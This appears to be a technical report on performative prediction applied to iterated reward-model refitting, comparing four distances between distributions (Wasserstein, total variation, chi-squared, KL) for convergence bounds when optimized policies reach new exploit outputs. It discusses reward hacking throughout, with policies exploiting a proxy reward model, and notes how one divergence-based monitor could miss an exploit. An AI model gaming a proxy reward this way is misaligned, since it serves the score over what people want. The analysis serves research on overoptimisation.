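# Which distance between distributions should bound a refitting loop when exploits reach new outputs

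## Refitting loops and the promise of a sensitivity bound

Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning theory that studies models whose use changes the data they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set up its framework for cases such as a bank that fits a model to past loans, uses it to predict which applicants will default, and sets its terms by the prediction. Applicants whom the model rates as risky get a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, add that applicants may also react to the model itself, for instance by changing their payment patterns. Either way, the bank soon faces data unlike those it used to fit the model, so it collects new records and fits a new model, which changes the data again. This cycle is a refitting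 loop.

Whether such a loop can settle is an old question. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that statistics and economic theory alone could never forecast the economy, because people act on the forecasts. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey *Performative Prediction*, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in the 1950s that some forecast will come true even after it is published. Their result assumes, importantly, that the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

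In the modern notation θ is the model, or more exactly the list of numbers that fixes it, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that follows when somebody deploys θ. The rule D, which assigns to each model the data it causes, is the distribution map. It has no memory: the same model always brings the same data, whatever came before. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly θ does on a single data point z, and a refit picks the model with the lowest average loss on the latest data:

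θ(next) = the θ′ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ′) over z drawn from D(θ).

When every fit is exact, the loop is called repeated risk minimization. A stable point is a model that best fits the data it causes. Refitting leaves it unchanged, so a bank that reached one could stop refitting.

### When the model is a reward model

In the loop considered here, a reward model replaces the bank's model. Language model developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of outputs, fit a reward model that predicts which output people prefer, and then train the language model to score highly on it. The reward model is a proxy, a fitted score that stands in for what people want. The language model is the policy, the system that chooses outputs, and before this training it is the base policy. Optimizing against a proxy tends to produce exploits, which are outputs that score well on the proxy but badly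 on what people want. Needlessly long answers are a familiar example. One remedy is to collect judgements of the new outputs, refit the reward model and train the policy again. In this loop, θ is the reward model and D(θ) is the labelled output of a policy optimized against it.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), ran this loop for four rounds and pointed out that it fits the definitions of performative prediction. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human judges, and the smallest proxies were a hundred times smaller. In the first round, policies that moved far from the base policy ended with negative scores from the judge. When every round restarted from the base policy, scores in the fourth round stayed positive and the gap between proxy and judge had narrowed. But the gains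 levelled off after about three rounds, and some exploitation remained under every variant. The best variant fitted each reward model to the judgements from all rounds so far, whereas the loop defined above uses only the latest data.

Theorists wrote most of their results for settings like the bank's, so applying them to reward models is an extension. The definitions allow it, since D may be any rule, but the data respond differently. In the credit-scoring simulation of Perdomo and colleagues, applicants face a penalty that grows with the square of any change to their records. Their best response to a linear model θ is to move their features from x to x − εθ, where the constant ε is larger when the penalty is weaker, so a slightly different model leads to a slightly different move. A policy in training faces only a penalty for leaving the base policy, if any. Wolf and colleagues set this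 penalty very low, and they concede that their loop generally fails the condition on D that the main convergence theorem needs.

### The theorem

One of the three numbers in that theorem is the sensitivity ε, the largest shift in the data distribution D(θ), in a stated distance, per unit of change in the model. If ε is 2 and two models differ by 0.1, the distributions they cause differ by at most 0.2.

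The second number, γ, is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss. A loss is γ-strongly convex if, at every data point, it lies above each of its tangents by at least γ/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact. Such a loss has no flat stretch, so the best fit is unique.

The third, β, limits how fast the gradient of the loss with respect to the model can change. A loss is β-jointly smooth if this gradient changes by at most β per unit of change in the model, and by at most β per unit of change in the data point.

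Write G(θ) for the refit that follows the deployment of θ. In their Theorem 3.5 Perdomo and colleagues prove that

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) · ‖θ − θ′‖.

If ε is below γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1, so each refit brings any two models closer together and the loop converges to a single stable point from any start. This happens because the shift in the data changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ per unit of change in the model, and the more sharply the loss curves, the less that change moves its lowest point. With a factor of 0.5, it takes seven refits to bring the model within a hundredth of its original distance from the stable point, and with 0.9 it takes 44.

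If the loss is not strongly convex, the loop may never converge, however small ε is. For example, take the loss βyθ, which is linear in θ, let θ range from −1 to 1, and let the outcome y equal εθ exactly. From any start other than 0, the loop ends up alternating between 1 and −1 forever. This is a problem for reward models, which are usually large neural networks whose loss is not even convex in the parameters.

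Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding even an approximately stable point by any method is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ exceeds the threshold of 1 by a small margin. PPAD is a class of problems that includes computing Nash equilibria, and nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for solving them.

### A coin that settles, and what it settles on

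Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX. Here μ is the real link between feature and coin, and ε is the strength with which the prediction feeds back on the outcome. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the loss is the squared error. The best fit simply matches the probability that the last model brought about, so

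θ(next) = μ + εθ.

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, refitting from 0 gives 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625, 0.2656 and so on, converging to μ/(1 − ε) ≈ 0.267. Each refit multiplies the distance to this limit by 1/4, which is exactly the factor in the theorem because β and γ both equal 2 for this loss and the coin's sensitivity is ε.

The stable point is not the best model, however. Its average loss on the data it causes is 0.179, while the loss at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4 is 0.170. For X = +1, this second model predicts heads with probability 0.9 when the true probability is 0.8. But overstating the probability pushes the coin further from even odds, which makes it easier to predict, and this lowers the loss by more than the error raises it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A single refit would pull θ back to 0.3.

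The gap is small here but can be arbitrarily large elsewhere. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) built a case in which the loop converges to the worst possible model. The data sit at the single point z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, which is below the threshold, each refit turns θ into 0.75θ, so the loop converges to 0. But a model's loss on its own data is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. Each refit therefore lowers the loss on the current data while raising the loss on the data that the new model produces.

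Wolf and colleagues write that a stable reward model would not be over-optimised, which seems too strong. Stability means only that no other available reward model better fits the judgements of the policy's current outputs. If the judges themselves fall for an exploit, a reward model that rates it highly fits their judgements, and the loop can converge there. Those judgements also carry little information about outputs that the policy does not produce. A theorem that guarantees convergence therefore rules out endless oscillation and runaway drift, but leaves open whether the loop converges to a good result.

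### Strong feedback and sudden jumps

Refitting can still settle when feedback is strong. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies the same kind of refit as the coin's, but for outcomes with no fixed upper limit, such as the time people spend watching a video. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 1.5, the refits run 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.95 and keep growing without limit. Adding a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the loss divides every refit by 1 + δ, so with δ = 1 the sequence becomes 0, 0.1, 0.175, 0.231 and settles at 0.4. A large enough penalty makes the refits converge under positive feedback of any strength, and the limit has the same direction as the real signal but not the same size.

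Hardt allows deployment to change the frequencies of the inputs in almost any way, as long as their support stays the same. The support is the set of inputs or outputs to which a distribution gives positive probability. Optimization against a proxy is likely to break this condition, at least in effect, by putting weight on outputs that the policy hardly ever produced before.

Jumps in the data can keep a refitting loop from settling. In Example 3.4 of Perdomo and colleagues, θ lies between 0 and 1 and the loss is the squared error. The outcome is always 0 if θ is at least 1/2, and always 1 otherwise. If 1 is deployed, the data are all zeros and the refit is 0, which then makes the data all ones and the next refit 1. The loop alternates forever, and no stable point exists. Its loss is 1 in every round, the largest possible, whereas keeping θ at 1/2 would give a loss of only 1/4. No finite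 sensitivity bound holds for this map. The models 0.499 and 0.501 are 0.002 apart but their data are 1 apart, a ratio of 500, and closer pairs on either side of 1/2 give larger ratios.

In practice, cutoffs produce the same effect as in this example. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite public schools in Wisconsin, which step in to help students whose predicted score falls below a cutoff. A student's chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

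An optimized policy can jump just as abruptly. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.70 on the reward model and an exploit scores 0.69. A refit that raises the exploit's score by 0.02 barely changes the reward model, but a policy that always picks the top-scoring answer moves all of its probability from the honest answer to the exploit. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives the general result that the best policy varies continuously with the reward only under strong conditions, which ensure that the best action is unique. A penalty for leaving the base policy makes the change continuous, but if the penalty is light, a small change in reward can still shift the policy a lot.

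### Four ways to measure a shift

The size of a shift depends on how one measures the distance between two distributions. Perdomo and colleagues chose Wasserstein distance, and most of the later literature followed them, although Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that there are other ways to measure it. Four measures come up often, and *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) gives standard definitions of all four. In the formulas below, P is the distribution of outputs after a change of model, Q is the distribution before it, and the sums run over all outputs z.

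Wasserstein distance (W1) is the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other, like earth that somebody carts from one set of heaps to another:

W1(P, Q) = min E[d(X, Y)],

where the minimum runs over all ways of pairing a draw X from P with a draw Y from Q. The function d is the ground distance, the distance between single outputs, and whoever uses W1 has to supply it. W1 can be anything from 0 up to the largest ground distance between two outputs.

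Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. For a countable set of outputs it comes to half the sum of the separate differences, and it runs from 0 to 1:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|.

Chi-squared divergence is the average squared relative change in probability, with Q as the reference:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(z) − Q(z))² / Q(z).

It ranges from 0 to infinity, and is infinite if any output has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q. The order of P and Q matters, and authors differ in how they write it.

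KL divergence, also known as relative entropy, uses the density ratio P(z)/Q(z), an output's probability under one distribution divided by its probability under the other. It is the average logarithm of that ratio, taken under P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) log(P(z)/Q(z)).

It also ranges from 0 to infinity, depends on the order of P and Q, and is infinite if P gives positive probability to an output that has zero probability under Q.

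The condition ε < γ/β has no definite meaning until we specify the distance used to define ε. Which distance should we use if the policy can move to outputs that had zero or negligible probability before the latest refit and that nobody has yet seen?

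## What each distance requires of the loss, and what it reports for one exploit

The proof of the convergence theorem uses a distance between distributions at only one step. Everything before that step follows from the curvature of the loss and holds however one measures the shift in the data. The step requires both a bound on the distance, which limits how much probability moves or how far, and a limit on how much the loss can change along the way. Each distance therefore comes with its own condition on the loss, and a policy that moves to new outputs can break that condition too.

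### What all versions of the proof share

Let θ and θ′ be two deployed models, and let a = G(θ) and b = G(θ′) be the refits that follow them. Let F(φ) be the average loss of a model φ on the data D(θ), and H(φ) its average loss on D(θ′). By definition, a minimizes F and b minimizes H.

F is an average of γ-strongly convex losses, so it is γ-strongly convex itself. Comparing a and b in both directions gives

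F(a) ≥ F(b) + ∇F(b)·(a − b) + (γ/2)‖a − b‖²,

F(b) ≥ F(a) + (γ/2)‖a − b‖².

The second line needs no gradient term: a minimizes F, so the term cannot be negative and we may drop it. Adding the two lines leaves

∇F(b)·(b − a) ≥ γ‖a − b‖².

Since b minimizes H, a small step from b towards a cannot lower H, which means that ∇H(b)·(a − b) ≥ 0. Adding this to the left side turns it into (∇H(b) − ∇F(b))·(a − b), which is at most the length of the gradient difference times ‖a − b‖. Dividing by ‖a − b‖ gives

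γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ‖average of g over D(θ) − average of g over D(θ′)‖,

where g(z) is the gradient of the loss on data point z, taken at the model b. Perdomo and colleagues argue in essentially this way.

So two refits can lie far apart only if one function, g, has clearly different averages on the two sets of data. Any part of the loss that does not depend on the data cancels in the difference between those averages. For example, if a developer adds a penalty on large parameters to give the loss its curvature, the penalty contributes equally to both averages, so only the rest of the gradient matters.

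### Three ways to bound a difference of averages

Let P and Q again be the distributions after and before a change of model.

For Wasserstein distance, the difference of averages is the average of g(X) − g(Y) when X from P and Y from Q are paired to attain the minimum in the distance's definition. If g is β-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most β per unit of ground distance, this difference is at most β times the average distance between X and Y, which is β·W1. Perdomo and colleagues take this bound from a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, and *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) relies on the same theorem. The theorem also shows that W1 equals the largest difference in averages for any real-valued 1-Lipschitz function, so the bound cannot be improved without knowing more about g.

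Total variation needs no ground distance. The difference between the averages of g under P and Q is the sum of g(z)·(P(z) − Q(z)) over all outputs. If the norm of g never exceeds M, the norm of this sum is at most M times Σ|P(z) − Q(z)|, which is 2M·TV. g may change abruptly between two almost identical outputs, as long as its norm never exceeds M.

For chi-squared divergence, rewrite the same sum as an average under Q:

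Σ Q(z) · g(z) · (P(z) − Q(z))/Q(z).

The last factor is the relative change in the probability of z, and its mean square under Q is χ²(P‖Q). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. So if the mean square of ‖g‖ under Q is at most M², the difference is at most M·√χ²(P‖Q). This condition allows g to be very large at outputs that are rare enough under Q.

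The condition on the loss that works for total variation (TV) also works for KL divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(KL/2), so if the gradient is bounded by M, its expected values under the two distributions differ by at most M·√(2KL).

| Distance | Condition on the gradient g | Definition of ε | Contraction if |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | changes by at most β per unit of ground distance | W1 ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ | εβ < γ |
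| Total variation | norm at most M | TV ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ | 2εM < γ |
| Chi-squared | mean square at most M² under the reference | χ² ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖² | √ε·M < γ |

Published theorems use all three pairings, with some variation. *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (Li and Wai, 2024) puts the conditions for W1 and total variation on the loss itself, because its proof compares average losses. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) uses chi-squared but bounds the gradient at every data point. It applies Cauchy–Schwarz to the difference between the two refits' predictions.

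For chi-squared, ε stands under a square root because chi-squared scales with the square of a small change in probability. If a coin's chance of heads goes from 0.5 to 0.5 + δ, total variation is δ and chi-squared is 4δ², so halving δ halves total variation but quarters chi-squared. The natural sensitivity condition therefore bounds chi-squared by ε times the square of the distance between the models, as Mofakhami and colleagues do, and taking the root leaves √ε. If the condition used the plain distance instead, it would bound the change in the average gradient by M·√ε times the root of the distance. For models 0.0001 apart, that root is 0.01, a hundred times the distance. However small ε was, such a bound could not guarantee that nearby models move closer together.

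The three values of ε are different quantities, so a loop with ε = 0.1 in total variation is not necessarily more stable than one with ε = 0.5 in W1. For W1, ε also depends on the unit of ground distance. Measuring length in characters instead of words might multiply W1 by five and divide β by five, but only their product enters the theorem.

### Which losses meet which condition

For squared error on an outcome with no upper limit, W1 works but total variation does not. The gradient of the loss ½(y − θ)² is θ − y, which changes by exactly 1 per unit of y, so β = 1, but no M bounds the gradient's size. If outcomes and predictions both lie between 0 and 1, the gradient is at most 1 in size, and total variation works too.

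Reward models are nearly the opposite case. Their usual loss penalizes the model whenever the preferred output of a comparison scores too low. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, and every output's list of features has length at most 1. The gradient of the loss on one comparison then has norm at most 2, whatever the outputs are. But its direction depends on which output people preferred. Two comparisons between almost identical texts, with opposite verdicts, can have gradients that point in opposite directions. So β is moderate only if the ground distance keeps opposite verdicts well apart, even where the texts barely differ. (In a deep network the features change during training as well, so the bound of 2 is not guaranteed.)

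Breaking the condition can destroy convergence, however insensitive the data are. Perdomo and colleagues show this for W1 with the loss

C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)²,

where the outcome y always equals εθ. The map has sensitivity ε in W1. The gradient of the first term, however, is Cy as long as yθ is above −1 and drops to 0 below that, so no β limits its change. If C is large enough, the refits alternate between 2 and −1/(2ε) forever. With ε = 0.01 they alternate between 2 and −50, and a smaller ε makes the swings wider.

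The condition on the loss has to cover outputs that no deployed model has produced yet. Perdomo and colleagues require it on the union of the supports of D(θ) over all models θ, including models that nobody has deployed. Mofakhami and colleagues define M as the largest gradient over all inputs, labels and models. A developer has only the outputs collected so far, and an estimate of β or M from those outputs gives little information about a region the policy has not yet reached, unless the form of the loss guarantees a limit, as with the comparison loss above.

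### One exploit in every distance

Suppose a policy has output distribution Q, and an exploit x* has probability q under it. After a refit, the policy produces x* in a share α of the cases where it would have produced something else or, very rarely, x* itself. In the remaining cases it behaves as before. The new distribution is

P(z) = (1 − α)·Q(z) for every other output, and P(x*) = q + α(1 − q).

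Only x* gains probability, and it gains α(1 − q). The largest difference between the probabilities of any event is therefore

TV = α(1 − q).

To turn Q into P, one carries a share α of the whole distribution to x*. This costs α times the average ground distance from a draw of Q to x*:

W1 = α · (average distance from Q to x*).

No cheaper plan exists. The distance to x* is itself a 1-Lipschitz function, and its average falls by exactly this amount.

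In chi-squared divergence, every old output loses the fraction α of its probability, and these losses contribute α²(1 − q). The exploit contributes α²(1 − q)²/q. Together they come to

χ²(P‖Q) = α²(1/q − 1).

In KL divergence, the exploit contributes P(x*)·ln(P(x*)/q), and the old outputs contribute (1 − α)(1 − q)·ln(1 − α), which is slightly negative. When q is much smaller than α, the sum is close to

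KL(P‖Q) ≈ α·ln(α/q) + (1 − α)·ln(1 − α).

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use this calculation for language models and shorten the result to α·ln(α/q).

Let α be 0.01 and q be 10⁻¹², so that an output the old policy gives about once in a trillion answers becomes one answer in a hundred. The average distance to x* depends on the chosen ground distance. The same exploit might be 0.1 from ordinary answers in an embedding (a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text), but 100 from them when distance is the number of words that must change. The fourth column of the table gives the resulting bound on the change in the average gradient, with β = M = 1. If the two deployed models are 0.01 apart, the last column shows how large γ must be for the bound to guarantee that their refits are less than 0.01 apart.

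| Distance | Average distance to x* | Value | Bound on the change in average gradient | γ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | – | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 |
| W1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| W1 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| KL(P‖Q) | – | 0.22 | 0.66 | 66 |
| χ²(P‖Q) | – | 10⁸ | 10⁴ | 10⁶ |

The five distances require curvatures that differ by a factor of ten million for the same exploit. If q were 10⁻⁴ instead, total variation would still be 0.01, while KL would be 0.037 and chi-squared about 1. At q = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, KL would be about 2.2 and chi-squared 10⁹⁶. Each tenfold decrease in q adds only 0.023 to KL but multiplies chi-squared by ten. Kwa and colleagues obtained a KL divergence of 13.35 at the same α for a high-scoring text found by automated search, because its q was even smaller.

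We can compare these bounds with the true change. Because P mixes Q with a single output, the average gradient changes by exactly

α · (g(x*) − average of g under Q).

This expression contains the exploit's new share and the gradient at the exploit. It does not contain the ground distance, and q affects it only through the old average, to which x* hardly contributes. If no gradient is longer than 1, the difference in the brackets is at most 2 and the true change is at most 0.02. Total variation gives a bound of exactly 0.02, while chi-squared gives a bound 500,000 times larger.

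The chi-squared bound is so large because its condition limits only the mean square of the gradient under Q. Since x* has probability 10⁻¹², a gradient of length 10⁶ there would add just 1 to that mean square. With a share of 0.01, the same gradient would change the average by 10⁴, which is the bound in the table. The chi-squared bound therefore covers losses that are a million times steeper at the exploit than at ordinary outputs. A loss whose gradient never exceeds 1 does not need this coverage. But if a model predicts the cost of an output with squared error, and x* causes a cost of a million, the gradient at x* is about that large. A developer who estimated M = 1 from old outputs would then have relied on a total-variation bound of 0.02 when the true change was about 10,000.

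W1 can fail at a new output in another way. Suppose β is 1 among the old outputs, and x* lies 0.1 away from them in the embedding. The bound in the table is then 0.001. If the gradient at x* has length 1 but points the opposite way from the old gradients, which also have length 1, the true change is 0.02, twenty times the bound. The theorem still holds, because β must be at least 20 once x* counts as a possible output, which raises the bound to at least 0.02. When x* lies 100 away, the bound with β = 1 is too large, at fifty times the largest change that gradients of length 1 allow.

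### Which distribution comes first

For new outputs, the order of the distributions in chi-squared and KL divergence matters a great deal. Let q be 0, so that the old policy never produces x* and both χ²(P‖Q) and KL(P‖Q) are infinite. In the reverse order, the denominator of chi-squared is the new distribution. The old outputs contribute α²/(1 − α), the exploit contributes α²/α = α, and the total is

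χ²(Q‖P) = α/(1 − α).

For α = 0.01, the reversed χ² divergence, χ²(Q‖P), is 0.0101. The reversed KL divergence, KL(Q‖P), is −ln(1 − α), or about 0.01005. In this order, the exploit counts no more than any other output that now has a probability of 1%. The loss of old outputs is what makes the reversed divergences large. If the policy stops producing an answer it used to give, both are infinite, even when nothing new has appeared.

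The χ² notation is easy to misread because papers differ on which distribution goes in the denominator. Mofakhami and colleagues put the second one there, as this report does, but Li and Wai put the first one there when they restate their condition. For the same exploit, "χ²(old, new)" can therefore be infinite or 0.0101, depending on which convention the reader assumes, so it is safer to say which distribution is in the denominator.

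The order of the arguments makes no difference in the theorem of Mofakhami and colleagues, because the sensitivity condition applies to both (θ, θ′) and (θ′, θ) and bounds the divergence by the same right-hand side. The order does matter when only one divergence is computed after each refit. A monitor based on χ²(Q‖P) would show little change if an exploit took 1% of the outputs.

The reversed divergence can still give a valid bound, but M² must then limit the mean square of the gradient under the new distribution. The new policy produces the exploit with gradient length 10⁶ in 1% of cases, so the mean square is about 10¹⁰ and its root about 10⁵. Multiplying by √0.0101, which is about 0.1, gives 10⁴, which matches the true change. The danger now appears in M rather than in the divergence, and someone who looks only at old outputs will miss it.

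The order also matters for methods that prepare for errors in the distribution map. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a proposal by Xue and Sun, which takes an estimate of the map and looks for the model with the lowest worst-case loss over all maps within a KL divergence of ρ from the estimate. The candidate distribution comes first in that divergence and the estimate second. If the estimate gives x* zero probability, so does every candidate within any finite ρ, and the worst case never includes the exploit. If the estimate gives x* a probability of 10⁻¹², a ρ of 0.22 allows candidates that give it about 1%. The method's protection against a new output therefore depends heavily on how much probability the estimate gives to outputs missing from the data.

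### What a small value in one distance implies for the others

The measures limit one another. Gibbs and Su collect the relevant inequalities in their review:

- (smallest gap between two outputs) × TV ≤ W1 ≤ (diameter) × TV
- TV ≤ √(KL/2)
- TV ≤ ½√χ²
- KL ≤ ln(1 + χ²)

The diameter is the largest ground distance between any two outputs. Both inequalities for W1 follow from how plans move probability. Every plan must move at least a share TV of the probability, and some plan moves exactly that much. Each piece moved travels at least the smallest gap and at most the diameter. The inequality between total variation and chi-squared follows from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz step above to the size of the relative changes. The last inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and the average of P(z)/Q(z) under P is 1 + χ²(P‖Q).

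If the chi-squared divergence is small, KL and total variation must be small too, and so must W1 if the diameter is moderate. Mofakhami and colleagues and Li and Wai both conclude that sensitivity in chi-squared is a stronger assumption about the data than sensitivity in W1. A sensitivity of ε in chi-squared implies one of at most (diameter/2)·√ε in W1. For texts of up to 1,000 words, with ground distance measured in changed words, the factor diameter/2 is 500. The W1 bound may therefore be of little practical use, because β times the converted sensitivity has to stay below γ.

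Conversely, total variation and KL can be small when chi-squared is large. The exploit above has a total variation of 0.01 and a KL of 0.22, but a chi-squared divergence of 10⁸. Making q smaller raises chi-squared without limit, while total variation stays near 0.01. No function of KL bounds chi-squared from above for all distributions.

A change can be small in W1 but large in total variation, or the reverse. If all the probability moves from one point to another 0.001 away, W1 is 0.001 but total variation is 1, its maximum. If a probability of 1/n moves a distance of n, W1 is 1 for every n while total variation shrinks towards 0. A moderate smallest gap between points rules out the first case, and a moderate diameter rules out the second. When the ground distance counts changed words, two different texts are at least 1 apart, so W1 can never be smaller than total variation. In an embedding,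 different texts may be extremely close together, and the smallest gap then gives no useful protection.

An average can change greatly even when total variation and KL are both small. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a quantity has a heavy-tailed distribution under Q, meaning that extreme values are not exponentially rare, one can raise its average by any amount at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. For example, if values above t have probability 1/t² for every t ≥ 1, the average is 2, and values above a million have probability 10⁻¹². Raising that probability to 10⁻⁵, without changing the proportions among these values, brings the average to about 22. Total variation is then 0.00001 and KL about 0.00015. Chi-squared is 100, but its bound does not apply because the mean square of this quantity is infinite. Kwa and colleagues also prove that for a light-tailed quantity, the largest possible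 rise in the average shrinks to zero as KL does. KL therefore requires a weaker condition than a fixed bound M. The gradient may be unbounded, as long as very large values are exponentially rare under the old policy.

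## The case for Wasserstein distance

Of the four measures, only W1 accounts for how far probability moves. This matters most when people respond to a model by adjusting their records slightly, because every adjusted record is technically new.

### Small moves to new places

Perdomo and colleagues tested their theorem on 18,357 loan applicants from a public credit dataset. Applicants can change three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, and they make the best response described earlier, a shift of −εθ. Each applicant's record under θ is therefore at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ from the same applicant's record under θ′. W1 is the smallest average distance over all ways of moving the probability from one distribution to the other. Matching each applicant's two records is one such way, so W1 is also at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, and the map has sensitivity ε.

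Total variation, chi-squared and KL give no bound here. Perdomo and colleagues treat the 18,357 records as the whole population. If ε is 0.5 and two models differ by 0.01 in the weight of one adjustable feature, every record moves by 0.005 and, barring coincidences, lands where there was no record before. Total variation is then 1, and chi-squared and KL are infinite in both directions. The same holds if the models differ by a millionth, so no finite sensitivity exists in any of these measures, and a theorem that uses them does not cover this loop. Yet the loop converges within a few refits when ε is small.

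The problem is less severe if the data have a smooth distribution, but the other measures then depend heavily on the data's spread. The table shows the effect of moving the mean of a Gaussian by 0.1.

| Standard deviation | W1 | Total variation | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | almost 1 | 50 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

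A policy that training has narrowed to a few kinds of answer resembles the bottom row. A slight change in all its answers would appear as a very large change in every column except W1.

Perdomo and colleagues also verify sensitivity for Gaussian families in which the model sets both the means and the standard deviations. If θ lists μ and σ, and D(θ) has means ε₁μ and standard deviations ε₂σ, the sensitivity in W1 is the larger of |ε₁| and |ε₂|. Chi-squared can be infinite in such a family even though every member has positive density on the whole line. When the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.5, W1 is 0.40, but the average squared density ratio diverges because extreme values become so much more common.

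W1 can also have a finite sensitivity when individuals react abruptly. Suppose that applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that a bank lends to anyone with at least 0.5, and that applicants will raise their scores by up to 0.2 to get a loan. Everyone between 0.3 and 0.5 then moves to exactly 0.5. If the bank raises the cutoff to 0.51, these applicants move to 0.51, except those between 0.30 and 0.31, who give up and return to their original scores. The two distributions are 0.0039 apart in W1, and in general W1 is at most 0.4 times the change in the cutoff. Total variation is 0.21, and it stays above 0.2 however little the cutoff changes, because a fifth of all applicants now share a score that almost none had before.

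This reasoning assumes that larger changes take more money or effort. People under that constraint will not go far, and only a few will be nearly indifferent between moving and staying. A policy that always picks the top-scoring output faces no penalty for distance. When a tiny refit makes it jump from an honest answer to an exploit, W1 equals the full ground distance between the two outputs, so the policy's sensitivity measured in W1 is not finite there either. The usual penalty for leaving the base policy is a KL divergence, which discourages improbable outputs but ignores how far they lie from ordinary ones. The argument is therefore much stronger for loan applicants than for policies.

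Another argument for W1 is that refits use samples. The total variation distance between a continuous distribution and a sample from it is 1 at any sample size, whereas the W1 distance shrinks as the sample grows. Perdomo and colleagues use this to prove that refits on samples come within any chosen distance δ of the stable point with high probability, if ε is below γ/(2β) and each round's sample is large enough. But the required sample size grows like (1/(εδ))^m, where m is the number of values in a data point. For the credit data m is 11, so halving δ multiplies the required sample size by 2,048.

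That growth seems to come from W1 rather than the loop. If the gradient has norm at most M, its average over n samples has a typical error of at most M/√n in any number of dimensions, so strong convexity limits the refit's error to about M/(γ√n). With M = γ = 1 and 10,000 samples, this is 0.01. The convergence of samples in W1 is therefore a weak reason to prefer it. However, anyone estimating W1 between two sets of high-dimensional embeddings does face the dimension problem.

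### What a W1 bound guarantees

The convergence factor εβ/γ is the best that these three constants allow. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that some loops with exact refits shrink the distance to the stable point no faster than this. The coin is a simple case, since each refit multiplied the distance by exactly εβ/γ.

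Khorsandi and colleagues also ask whether it helps to keep older data, as the best variant in Wolf and colleagues' experiment did. In their example, each round of data adds information about just one more parameter, so after t rounds, no mixture of the data collected so far contains anything about the remaining parameters. They conclude that no such mixture can guarantee a factor below half of εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.8, each parameter in their example has two thirds of the previous one's value at the stable point, so the remaining distance shrinks by no more than about a third per round.

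This shows that the W1 theorem's bound is tight under its assumptions, but it does not favour W1 over its rivals, since Khorsandi and colleagues prove a matching result for a chi-squared version. It also does not show that a typical loop behaves as badly as the bound allows. In the credit simulation, γ is about 0.054 and β is at least 2, so the theorem covers only ε below 0.03. Perdomo and colleagues ran a smaller version with two features, which still converged at ε = 25, about 900 times this threshold, but oscillated at ε = 100.

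W1 also limits how far a stable point can be from the best model, the one with the lowest loss on the data it causes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two are at most 2Lε/γ apart if the loss changes by at most L per unit of ground distance. For the coin, L is at most 1 if θ stays below 1/2, so the bound is 0.25, and the true gap is 0.133. In Miller and colleagues' example, where the loop converges to the worst model, L grows with the range of θ. If θ may lie between −R and R, the bound is 1.5R and the true gap is R, so the bound is not reassuring. Total variation gives a similar bound if the loss has a limited range.

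### Preparing for outputs that nobody expects

Methods that prepare for errors in the distribution map look for a model that does well on the worst distribution in a ball, which is the set of all distributions within a chosen radius ρ of the expected one. A KL ball excludes every distribution that gives probability to outputs the expected one lacks. A Wasserstein ball of any positive radius includes some of these distributions, because moving a small enough amount of probability to a new output keeps the distance within ρ.

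*Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) shows that the worst-case distribution in its KL ball multiplies the probability of each data point by a factor proportional to e^(ℓ/μ), where ℓ is the loss at that point and a smaller μ corresponds to a larger radius ρ. Data points with a high loss therefore gain weight.

The shift that a KL ball allows also depends on the spread of the data. Xue and Sun take a Gaussian outcome z with standard deviation σ and the loss θz. The worst case within a KL radius of ρ raises the average loss by √(2ρ)·σ·|θ|, as much as moving the mean by √(2ρ)·σ would. With ρ = 0.02, the mean can move by 0.2 if σ is 1, but only by 0.002 if σ is 0.01. With a W1 ball of radius 0.2, it can move by 0.2 in both cases.

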